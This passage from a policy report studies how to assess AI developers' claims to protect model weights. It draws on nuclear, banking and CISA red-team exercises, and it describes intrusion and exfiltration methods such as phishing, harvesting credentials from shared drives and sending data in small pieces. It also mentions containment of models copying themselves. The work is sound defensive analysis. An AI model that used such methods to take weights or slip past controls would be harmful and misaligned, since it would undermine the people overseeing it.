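The Inspector General saw no cheating at the three exercises the office observed, and thought the NRC's inspectors could probably detect irregularities. But an employee of a plant owner, on loan to the institute, may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of the owner's plants. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian objected that plants received 8 to 12 weeks' notice anyway, and that some referees were plant volunteers with no security experience. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended making the exercises less artificial.

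The nuclear industry told the NRC that a single permanent team of independent attackers would become so skilled that it exceeded the design-basis threat. AI developers could make the same complaint about a very good red team. If a security claim states the attackers' number, budget and time, both sides have a way to settle the complaint, though the claim can't fully standardise skill.

The nuclear industry still manages the mock attack teams. According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, two plant owners (Entergy and NextEra) run the other, and NRC inspectors and special-forces advisers oversee both.

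### How the nuclear test is changing

Until 2026, a plant that lost an exercise received a "Green" violation, the NRC's lowest grade of significance. NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) to stop issuing violations for losing and to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective". They argued that time-outs and simulated weapons distort results, and that the labels had produced a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Plants would still have to correct weaknesses. Staff acknowledged that people might see plants as less accountable, and might doubt the independence of tests that plants helped to design.

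The commissioners accepted the shift towards learning and gave plants a larger part in writing scenarios. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the plant will conduct a single exercise and the agency will only observe. This goes further than the staff's recommendation, which was for two exercises according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Lyman calls the change legally dubious because the 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations. The NRC defends the revised programme as a better use of plants' resources and points out that it keeps the power to review and approve scenarios.

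The simulated attacks may also become easier to defeat. NRC staff plan to evaluate an industry scoring method that would cap how many features of the design-basis threat one scenario can combine. They also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings. A plant could then pass by defeating a weaker attacker than its rules specify. Staff also expect the yearly report to Congress to change, because there would be no formal outcomes to count. An AI developer that copied this approach might learn a lot from its exercises, but it would lose the pass-or-fail result that can show a protection claim is false.

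Lessons from nuclear exercises apply only partly to AI developers. A mock armed assault is loud and brief, and the defenders know roughly when it will come. A good result therefore shows that guards can respond, but it is little evidence that anyone would notice a thief quietly copying files for months. The closest match is the exercises at two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium, because these sites must prevent theft as well as sabotage. The NRC tested one of them in 2025. Inspectors examine plants' computer security separately, and it accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants that year.

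### Banks that supervisors already watch

Large UK financial firms undergo tests that more closely resemble an attack on an AI developer. Under a programme called CBEST, accredited companies gather intelligence on a firm and attack its live systems, imitating states, criminal gangs or malicious insiders. The approach resembles the EU's procedure for banks. The Bank of England runs CBEST with the UK's two other financial regulators, and its *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth year.

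The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine, so the figure does not show how often testers reached their goal. The regulators did not publish how many attempts failed or how many firms kept the testers from their final targets.

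The weaknesses testers found were mostly ordinary, and the regulators called some of them "foundational". They included unpatched machines, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and administrators with more access than they needed. Some firms' help desks did little to verify who was calling. Other firms had not separated their software development systems from the systems that run the business. Monitoring, including for data leaving the network, was often poorly tuned.

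These firms have supervisors, security budgets and good reason to expect a test, yet they still have basic faults. The results can't show whether supervision reduced these faults, because there is no comparison with similar unsupervised firms. The regulators now ask firms to check that each repair works and reduces exposure, as well as listing completed repairs. They also press firms to change testers between assessments so that different people try different methods.

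Much of this applies to AI developers, who also depend on cloud suppliers, help desks and staff with powerful accounts. The most common attack scenarios in 2025 were compromised suppliers, deceived employees and malicious insiders, and outsiders reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview. A missing barrier between development and production would be at least as serious at an AI developer, because development systems often hold complete copies of the weights. The main difference is that a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, so it can rely more on responding quickly after a break-in than an AI developer can.

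### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA is allowed to test federal agencies without their permission. In early 2023, its red team began an unannounced attack on a large civilian agency (CISA, 2024). Federal agencies must follow the government's security rules, but CISA did not publish how the agency had scored in earlier control reviews. The case therefore shows what happened in a network with many controls, but it does not prove that a fully compliant network would have been compromised.

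The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. From there it took over a group of Solaris servers, but it had no passwords for the separate Windows network. It got into that network by phishing an employee. The team then found a former employee's file of passwords for powerful accounts on an open shared drive. Two of those accounts had kept the same password for more than eight years. The team eventually used the passwords in the file to take control of the whole Windows domain. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team also used the agency's connections to reach a machine at another government organisation.

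Nobody stopped the testers for five months, and then they revealed themselves to the defenders. The agency had tools that could detect them, and its security software caught the first phishing program, but staff did not always review alerts daily. A system administrator spent weeks investigating odd activity without the central security team knowing. Defenders did not monitor one type of internet traffic because they thought their parent organisation was doing so. The testers could also read some of the detection rules and place their files where the rules did not apply.

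In one failure especially relevant to the theft of weights, a fault in the testers' software sent 8 GB of traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as abnormal. At that rate, sending out the 62.5 GB in the example protection claim would take eight afternoons.

The defenders were also used to catching the agency's own red team, which relied on particular methods. A new team with different methods evaded nearly all their detection rules. A developer whose staff reliably catch the weekly automated attack could likewise miss attacks that use other methods.

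### An operator that fought back

The other exercise that CISA published in 2024 took place at an infrastructure operator that had asked for it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the agency's team sent phishing messages to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious programs, but security software that the team did not know about blocked both.

The team got in anyway, through a "web shell", a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on a server. A participant in the operator's scheme for reporting flaws had probably left it there. The operator's security staff had warned managers that the server's software was outdated, and the managers had accepted the risk. Staff later put a protective filter in front of the server but set it only to monitor traffic, not to block it.

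The testers then found 61 private keys, which work like passwords, on a shared drive, including keys to accounts that controlled hundreds of servers. They could read everyone's files because the operator had turned off a default protection to suit a few old systems. About two weeks after getting in, they controlled the Windows domain. AI research clusters also commonly keep many people's files on shared storage, so a similar exception could expose accounts that have access to weights.

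These defenders did much better than the agency's. They cut off the team's access to all but four machines and noticed that someone was using a powerful key at unusual times. But they started hunting only after CISA had formally reported the flaw, so the exercise does not show that they would have found a real intruder. They later agreed to watch the team without blocking it, so some of its later progress was unopposed. They missed most of the activity on the Windows side throughout.

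The team also tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data. The first attempt failed, probably because a proxy (a server that relays internet traffic) blocked it. The team then successfully sent all of the data in 100 MB pieces. The operator cut the connection hours later. An AI developer that limits the size of each transfer, but not the total, would have the same weakness, and a thief could take 62.5 GB in 625 such pieces.

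### Where controls held and how attackers got round them

The two CISA reports also record the controls that worked, which makes them more useful than a list of failures.

| Control | What it stopped | What the testers did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-management tool at the agency | Two common ways of reusing stolen login data | Used accounts that nobody had enrolled in the tool |
| Different passwords for Solaris and Windows | Moving directly from one to the other | Sent phishing messages to Windows users |
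| Security software at the operator | The phishing programs | Found the forgotten web shell |
| Strong password policy | Cracking the password of any of 115 service accounts | Took keys and certificates from shared storage |
| Proxy, probably | Sending 1 GB at once | Sent ten smaller pieces |
| Separate network for industrial equipment | Reaching the equipment itself | Reached a monitoring screen, then ran short of time |

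Basic controls clearly made the testers work harder. They had to abandon routes, look for other accounts and rebuild access, and they still hadn't breached the separate industrial network when the exercise ended. A weaker or less patient attacker might have given up at several of these points. But neither report measured how many hours of work each control added, so the controls can't be ranked from this evidence.

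In most rows, the control worked as intended and the testers found something it did not cover. The identity tool protected only enrolled accounts, and the password policy did not protect a key that anyone with access to the drive could copy. An assessor at an AI developer should therefore ask for a list of exceptions to each control, such as accounts outside the login system or old machines with special settings, and give it to the testers.

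These cases do not show how often such networks are breached, because CISA publishes exercises that offer lessons, and uneventful exercises offer fewer. CISA writes that gaining access to Active Directory, the system that manages Windows accounts, is "not unusual" in its engagements, and that defenders who can secure and monitor it well are rare. The Bank of England also reports its most significant findings but no pass rate. Of the three programmes, only the nuclear one has published failures alongside the total number of exercises. Its failure rate applies to announced attacks on guarded buildings, so AI developers can't use it to estimate how often their own defences would fail.

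## How much controls and test results should each count

AI developers can't use a failure rate from another sector, so an assessor has to judge a protection claim from the developer's own controls and tests. These will sometimes support different conclusions, so the assessor should choose a rule for combining them before seeing the results. After that, it is tempting to pick the rule that gives the more convenient answer.

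### Four possible rules

Under a gate rule, the developer must have the listed controls in place before testers start. This saves money. Testers at UK banks keep finding problems that a much cheaper review could have caught, such as unpatched machines and passwords in spreadsheets. RAND likewise recommends that developers generally have mature versions of one level's controls before paying for the next level's.

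The drawback is that gates tend to accumulate controls. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one successful attack can show that a set of controls is insufficient, but no observation can show that a control is unnecessary. A system that has gone without the control for years may just not have suffered the relevant attack yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password was safe. Controls are therefore added after new attacks, but no evidence can justify removing them. A developer could also use an unfinished list of controls as an excuse to postpone its test. An assessor can reduce both problems by including only basic controls in the gate, such as a register of copies and prompt patching, and by setting a firm date for the test.

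Under a veto rule, a successful attack overrides any control score. The argument for this is that the developer claimed a certain attacker could not take the weights, and testers with no more money, time or access than that attacker have taken the dummy file that stands in for them. However, a veto gives the developer a reason to hire testers who will fail. The veto should apply only to results that the developer named in advance, because otherwise any minor finding could invalidate the claim.

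A weighted score adds up marks for controls and tests. It lets outsiders compare companies and track each company's progress from year to year, and it rewards partial improvements that the other rules ignore. But it lets strengths hide a fatal weakness. A developer with excellent encryption, guards and staff training would score well even if a forgotten copy of its model weights sat on an open server.

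*The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) criticises a manual that counts each of ten types of control as a tenth. This method depends on the assumption that all controls are alike in some measurable way. Even if all ten together closed a hole, five would not necessarily half-close it, because each of the ten has to be in place.

The fourth rule treats controls as the main evidence at levels where no available tester matches the attacker. RAND identified eight ways to get at weights that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A hired team can't, for example, press for access as an investor, so its failure to get the weights is no evidence that a state would fail. For that route, the assessor can only examine how the developer vets investors and limits their influence. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on expert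 judgement about controls at the levels where RAND's experts disagreed most.

### What a clean test is worth

If a team takes the dummy file within the limits of the claim, the claim is false, and the developer can't claim protection against stronger attackers either. A failed attack never proves the claim true, but statistics can show how much evidence it provides.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

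1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 3 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 63 percent. The bound falls to 26 percent after 10 failed attempts and 5 percent after 60. The EU procedure for banks requires at least three attack scenarios. Even if the testers failed in all three, an attacker could still succeed more than half the time. A 5 percent success rate is still a concern if many people want the weights, because 20 independent attempts at that rate have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

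No developer will pay for 60 full red-team exercises, but developers could afford 60 attacks by an AI model. These would cost about $10,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Repetition is useful because AI attackers are inconsistent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks on a target with known weaknesses. The least successful model, a version of Qwen, fully exploited the target in 25 percent of its runs, while Gemini Flash-Lite did so in 85 percent. A single run by the Qwen model would therefore have had a 75 percent chance of missing a way in that was known to exist. The study recommends repeated trials, perhaps 100, reported with confidence intervals.

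But 60 attacks are rarely 60 independent attempts. Suppose three models make 20 runs each, and each model finds the route either on every run or on none. The developer then has only three independent attempts, and the upper bound goes back up to 63 percent. Human teams also share training, tools and habits, though probably less than models do.

The bound also applies only to attackers like the testers. RAND notes that defending against an attacker who can exploit two unknown software flaws is very different from defending against one who can exploit fifty. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop the first attacker, but the second can break through them one after another. Testers also can't fully learn a state's methods from past cases, because most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

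### Updating on a clean test

An assessor can combine controls and test results without giving either a fixed weight. The assessor bases an initial level of confidence on the controls, then adjusts it after seeing the test result. The inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose that 100 of 200 systems have a route that the attacker named in the claim could use to reach the weights, and the other 100 have none. A team with a 60 percent chance of finding an existing route tests them all. It finds nothing in the 100 secure systems or in 40 of the others, so 100 of the 140 clean results belong to secure systems. If a developer starts out 50 percent confident that its system has no such route, a clean test raises that confidence to 71 percent. A team with only a 20 percent chance of finding a route would return 180 clean results, 100 of them correct, so confidence would rise to just 56 percent.

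| Confidence from controls alone | After a clean test by the 60% team | After a clean test by the 20% team | After a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 71% | 56% | 0% |
| 80% | 91% | 83% | 0% |

A clean test can't make up for poor controls. With these inputs, a developer with strong controls and a weak test ends up at 83 percent, while one with weak controls and a much better test reaches only 38 percent. A successful attack, however, cancels out even the best controls.

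The starting figure is a judgement. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. An assessor would therefore struggle to justify starting at 80 percent for a busy, internet-connected research cluster, although the attacker named in the claim might not be able to find or use every flaw. A small, isolated system with few functions could deserve a higher figure.

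The team's chance of finding a route is easier to measure. Before the test, someone can plant ten weaknesses of varying difficulty that lead only to dummy files. If the team finds six, the best estimate of its chance is 60 percent, though with only ten weaknesses the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. If the odds that a real route exists were even before the test and the team finds none, the probability that there is none rises to between 59 and 85 percent. This assumes that the planted weaknesses are about as hard to find as real ones. The assessor should choose them, because the developer has a reason to plant easy ones.

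### What one published weighting produced

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Some criteria covered "containment measures", the security controls that keep a model from being stolen or copying itself to outside systems. A company could earn 60 percent of the marks for these by defining its measures precisely, and the other 40 percent by providing proof in advance that they suffice. If its process for third-party verification scored higher than these two parts combined, that score could replace them.

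Under the stricter rule in the last column below, each company gets only the lower of its marks for definition and proof.

| Company | Measures defined | Proof they suffice | Third-party verification | Published score | Lower of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 50% | 0% | 74% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 10% | 49% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
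| G42 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Naver and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Third-party verification didn't raise any company's score, because no company earned more for it than for the other two parts combined. The choice of rule affects the ranking more. Microsoft ranks second under the published weights and behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under the stricter rule, because it described its controls in detail but provided little evidence that they were enough.

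Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received only 25 percent for proof, even though their frameworks included testing. Stelling and colleagues treat red-teaming as a way to gather evidence, which does not by itself prove that measures are sufficient. Amazon earned 50 percent because it verified some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves.

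Stelling and colleagues' criterion doesn't require certainty. It also accepts evidence that the measures are likely to be enough, with stated levels of confidence, provided the company gives this evidence before it needs the measures. Without that option, a developer could object that the criterion asks for the impossible. By Herley's argument, no test can prove a system secure, and a formal proof also rests on assumptions about what an attacker can't do. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the developer may learn of it only from a successful attack. A developer could meet the criterion by publishing its starting estimate, the strength of its testers and the resulting confidence.

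The scores are based on what companies have documented about their security. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong but unpublished practices could score below one with weaker practices and better documentation. They also assessed whether a company had committed to a process without judging how good the process was. Amazon's 74 percent is therefore evidence that it explained its security well, but only weak evidence that its model weights are harder to steal than OpenAI's.

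### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose a developer has every control in the SL3 benchmark and claims two independent layers of protection, encryption and a network boundary. In a separate test of the boundary, testers start inside it with an unencrypted dummy file and get 70 GB of the file out. In a full red-team exercise, another team fails to break the encryption and gets nothing. A second developer has 90 percent of the controls, and its testers break neither layer.

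| Rule | All controls in place, one layer broken | 90% of controls in place, no layer broken |
|---|---|---|
| Controls as a gate | Passes the gate, but the rule doesn't settle what happens next | Fails, however good the test results |
| Test results as a veto | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted score, 60% controls and 40% tests | 80 out of 100 | 94 out of 100 |
| Controls as the main evidence | Passes | Depends on which controls are missing |

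The first developer's score of 80 includes half marks for its tests, since one of its two layers held. An assessor with a pass mark of 75 would approve it. But RAND counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system, so the developer can't claim to meet SL3.

The testers took more than the 62.5 GB that would refute the example protection claim, but they started with an unencrypted file, which the attacker in the claim would not have. Their result therefore does not refute the claim, but the claim now depends entirely on the encryption. An assessor should lower the estimated probability that the claim is true and set a date for repairing and retesting the boundary.

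How much the second developer's clean tests should count depends on which controls are missing. If its staff don't shred printed documents, the tests still count for almost as much as before. If it has no register of copies, nobody knows whether the testers attacked every copy, and the clean result may cover only the best-protected ones. The score would be 94 in both cases.

A sensible approach is to require basic controls before considering a claim, reject the claim if testing produces any result that the developer named in advance as disqualifying, and then use clean tests to adjust the confidence that the controls support. A weighted score can still help a developer track its progress, but the assessor shouldn't use it to approve a claim.

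### How a developer could game the evidence

A developer that wants a high control score will start with whatever is easiest to document. It can produce a certificate to show that it uses a recognised encryption standard, but reducing the number of researchers who can copy the model weights may take months of arguments and leave much less to show an assessor. Scoring every control equally makes this worse. With 100 controls worth one point each, a developer that skips only the output limit scores 99, although that limit may be the only thing that would stop a dishonest researcher. The assessor can avoid this by working through the routes in the security case, asking what would stop a thief on each one, and giving no credit for controls that stop nobody.

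A developer can also scope a test so that it will pass, for example by leaving out the research cluster or allowing too little time. Checking the scope against the register will expose a missing cluster, but it won't reveal a test that the developer never reported. Suppose the developer secretly hires three independent teams, each with a 60 percent chance of finding a route if one exists. If one does, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one team will find nothing, and the developer can publish only that team's report. If the assessor knew about this practice, the report would raise their confidence that no route exists from 50 to only 56 percent, about the same as a single test by a team with a 20 percent chance of finding the route.

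To prevent this, the developer should register every test with the assessor before it begins and account for each result. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a proposal for red-teaming the strategic decisions of company boards, has a grade for unavailable or withheld evidence and treats such a gap as a finding. An assessor could apply the same rule to a registered test whose report never arrives.

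Contracts can also reduce the temptation to hire weak testers. A developer could pay testers a large bonus for getting the dummy file out, since the file's hidden marker makes success easy to verify. It could also promise that managers won't lose their bonuses over a weakness that testers find and staff repair on time. The veto would still apply to the claim until the repair passes a retest.

### How the balance shifts from SL2 to SL5

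A clean test counts for less when the attacker is harder to imitate. The chances in the second column below are made up to illustrate this, and each row starts from even odds.

| Level | Testers' chance of finding a route the attacker could use | Confidence after a clean test | What should decide the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 80% | 83% | Basic controls as a gate, then mostly the test |
| SL3 | 60% | 71% | Controls and tests about equally, with a separate insider exercise |
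| SL4 | 20% | 56% | Mostly controls, supported by tests of each layer |
| SL5 | 5% | 51% | Almost entirely controls and the reasoning behind them |

At SL2, the attacker is one professional with a few weeks and $10,000, so a developer can hire someone better or run many AI attacks. If the basic controls are in place, another test by a different team will usually be more informative than another review of documents. At SL3, a developer can still hire a team comparable to the outside attackers, but it needs separate evidence about employees.

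At SL4 and above, few available testers can match the attacker's abilities. Testing one layer at a time partly compensates for this, but the assessor still has to judge whether a state could defeat several layers together. At SL5, a hired team's failure to find a way in is very weak evidence that the defenses would hold, so a developer shouldn't advertise it as proof of security.

A successful attack remains strong evidence at higher security levels. If ten hired testers can steal the weights, a state with a thousand people can too, so the veto should apply at every level. This is the main reason to keep testing at SL5, even though a clean result there is very weak evidence.

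The best use of extra money therefore depends on the security level. At SL2, it could pay for more tests. At SL5, RAND calls for formal verification of the hardware components critical to protecting the weights. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of attack, including some that no hired team could attempt, but only if the delivered chip matches the verified design and the attacker can't do anything the proof assumes is impossible. Inspectors and testers should concentrate on checking those assumptions.

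## Who should judge the results

An assessor has to judge how confident to be before a test, how good the testers were, and which missing controls matter, so two honest assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. A developer that chooses its own assessor can therefore look for an honest one who is likely to reach a favorable verdict.

### Who sets, tests, judges and decides

Judging the evidence is one of four jobs. The others are setting the standard, carrying out the test, and deciding the consequences, such as a repair deadline or a ban on release.

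| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Carries out the test | Judges the evidence | Decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own policy, such as Anthropic's in 2025 | The developer | Hired red-teamers | The developer | The developer |
| White House accord | The company | Internal team and hired auditor | Hired auditor | Committee of the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department sets a minimum; the developer writes the rest | Licensed verifier or its subcontractor | Licensed verifier | The developer makes repairs; the Commerce Secretary can halt a model in an emergency |
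| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government | Government evaluators | Government | Commerce Secretary |
| US nuclear plants, under the rules that end in 2028 | Nuclear regulator | Teams that the industry runs | Nuclear regulator | Nuclear regulator |

A developer that sets its own standard can lower that standard when it is about to miss it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to widen its exclusion for insiders in May 2025, but no outsider had to agree to the change.

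Testers who also judge the evidence have to grade their own work. If they can't reach the model weights, someone must decide whether the system was strong or the team was weak, and few teams will write that they weren't good enough. A firm that hopes to win the repair contract also has reason to exaggerate faults it can fix and to avoid annoying the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

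It also helps if the person who assesses the results doesn't decide what to do about them. An assessor who knows that a bad verdict would shut down a model the government relies on may read the evidence generously. If someone else decides whether to shut it down, the assessor can simply report the fault. But this works only if the decision-maker has to respond to the report, because a developer can ignore an assessor who has no power and can't reach anyone who does.

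### Six possible judges

| Judge | Skill | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Knows the systems best | Complete | None | Can repair faults, unless managers refuse |
| Hired security firm | Strong on attacks | What the contract allows | Needs the client's next contract | Its report |
| Accredited auditor | Strong on records, often weaker on attacks | Broad, under confidentiality rules | The client pays, but others can withdraw its accreditation | Can refuse a favourable opinion |
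| Independent non-profit | Often strong on AI models, less so on buildings and networks | By invitation | Better if it takes no fees, though donors have views too | Public criticism |
| Civilian regulator | Few specialists | A legal right, if the law grants one | Independent of the company, exposed to politics | Fines and orders |
| Intelligence or defence agency | Best on state attackers | By agreement or law | Independent of the company, but has uses for what it learns | Large, and mostly secret |

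The developer's own security team should judge any result first, because it can inspect any system without signing a contract and can fix a vulnerability the same day. Someone outside the team should make the final judgment, because the team would be judging its own work for managers who want to release the model.

A hired security firm can tell a narrow failure from a hopeless one, which a reader of the report may not be able to do. But the market for its work is small, with only about five frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If three specialised firms shared that market, each would have one or two such clients, and a single unwelcome verdict could cost a firm half or all of its income from frontier work.

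Accredited auditors follow established procedures for handling evidence and could lose their livelihood if their accreditor catches them skipping steps. However, they may mistake complete paperwork for a secure system. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires compliance auditors to have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, but such an expert may be able to tell whether a model will help make a weapon and still not know how to break into a computing cluster.

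A non-profit that takes no fees from developers can criticize them without losing income. METR, for example, published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. But a non-profit with no legal right of access needs the developer's invitation, and the developer might not invite it again.

Only a regulator can have both the right to enter a developer's premises and the power to punish the developer. Its main weakness is staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring government assessment before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. A regulator can also give up powers, as the US nuclear regulator did when it decided that plants would conduct their own exercises.

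In terms of skill, an intelligence agency has the strongest case for judging claims about state attackers. Its staff carry out such attacks themselves and know about intrusions that never became public. Nevo's proposal for government-led exercises relies on that skill.

The same agency might want to exploit a flaw it finds rather than report it. If its testers found a flaw in the network of a developer with customers in forty countries, the agency could use it to read foreign officials' conversations with the model, and perhaps to copy the weights for its own use. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The NSA reportedly kept one Windows flaw for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Attackers then used that tool in the WannaCry outbreak of 2017.

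A defence agency that judges the results may also be a customer that needs the model to stay available. Foreign buyers will ask whether a claim of protection against "states" includes the state that judged the results. This concern is plausible, since the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the White House accord's deadlines with the six companies, as Stan reports.

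No candidate is good at everything, so the work is best split. Up to SL3, hired testers can attack, a separate accredited assessor can judge the results, and a regulator can decide what happens next. From SL4 upwards, an intelligence agency should supply testers and advice, but a civilian body should judge the results. The agency should also be required to report every flaw it finds to the developer, and an official outside the agency should enforce this requirement.

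### How much an audit can promise

Even an independent assessor may see very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | What the auditor does | What confidence it supports | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at a particular system | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is right | The peak of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
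| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and examines risks across the company | Firmer conclusions about the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the full range of systems, processes and risks | Higher, but not enough to exclude serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks even what a dishonest company would try to hide | Rules out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

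These levels measure how much to trust an assessor's claim about a developer's security, unlike RAND's security levels, which describe the attacker that a system can stop. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer meets only SL2, and an AAL-1 audit that found SL4 would deserve little trust.

If a developer's register omits a forgotten copy of its weights, an AAL-1 auditor might read the register and the testers' report and miss the copy. An AAL-2 auditor could interview researchers and compare the register with records of how the company allocates its computing power. A heavily used cluster missing from the register would then stand out. If the developer had falsified those records to hide the cluster, only an AAL-4 audit would be expected to discover it, and nobody can yet carry one out.

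Brundage and colleagues also want a verdict to lapse automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

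The paper has more than forty authors, some from organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions that evaluate or certify products and might gain work from such a system. It lists their affiliations and states that the authors, apart from Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, don't necessarily agree with all of it. Its modest view of current practice is more persuasive because people who hope to sell audits have an incentive to exaggerate what audits can do now.

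### Choosing and paying the assessor

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its assessors. The US House of Representatives text bars a developer and its yearly compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. A developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire someone else the next year.

The licensed verifiers that check the largest developers would face closer control. The Commerce Department would license a verifier only if it had shown it was independent of the AI industry, and would require it to disclose its sources of funding. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording first. The department could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings, and Congress's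 audit office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and the developer hadn't fixed it. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill for this reason. In statements carried by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says "a competitive market of independent verifiers" will work if the verifiers answer for real outcomes.

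That argument is weaker for theft than for most other harms. If a model helps someone make a weapon, people will probably find out, and the verifier will suffer. If someone copies the weights without being noticed, the verifier's record is unaffected. Competition then rewards the verifiers that are easiest to satisfy. Suppose five verifiers hold licences, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of approving a developer with poor security. If the developer can sound out all five before hiring one, it has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that would approve it.

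The SAFE AI Act would remove this choice because, as Hashim and colleagues explain, it is the only one of the three bills under which the government does the testing itself. The government would select and supervise the evaluators, and presumably pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with about five developers to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. This is a good argument as long as the number of developers stays that small. But the government would have to hire people whom every developer also wants, and evaluators who spend years working alongside a company's staff may start to share their outlook.

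OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit proposal in September 2026, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The SAFE AI Act appeared in the first week of December, so developers have had little time to take a position on it. Under the White House accord, OpenAI and the five other signatories each hire their own auditor.

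States may add their own rules. A bill introduced in New York in May 2026 would require a third party to verify developers' compliance and would exclude a developer's affiliates from that role (New York State Senate, 2026). This is a weak test of independence, because a firm can be legally separate from a developer and still earn most of its income from it. The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state requirements for third-party audits (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

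### A small pool of testers

For SL4, RAND asks for testers who have dealt with capable foreign intelligence services. The testers also need to understand AI clusters, where the software is custom and both the chips and the researchers' daily activity are unusual. People usually gain the first kind of experience in government and the second at an AI developer, and few firms have staff with both.

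Testing five developers would take closer to a hundred people than thousands. If ten testers spent six months of every year attacking each developer, the work would take 1,300 person-weeks a year, or about 29 people working 45 weeks each. Insider exercises and tests of separate layers would add to that. Recruiting is the difficulty, because developers want the same people as defenders, and several are already hiring from US intelligence.

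Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified assessors worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period when people move between AI companies and audit firms. If half of the qualified people have worked for a developer recently, that rule halves the pool. One remedy is to apply the rule strictly to the lead assessor, who reaches the verdict, and more loosely to specialists who examine one component. Another is for organisations to share an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, and the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. A firm of former intelligence officers could then attack the network while AI specialists tested the interfaces to the weights.

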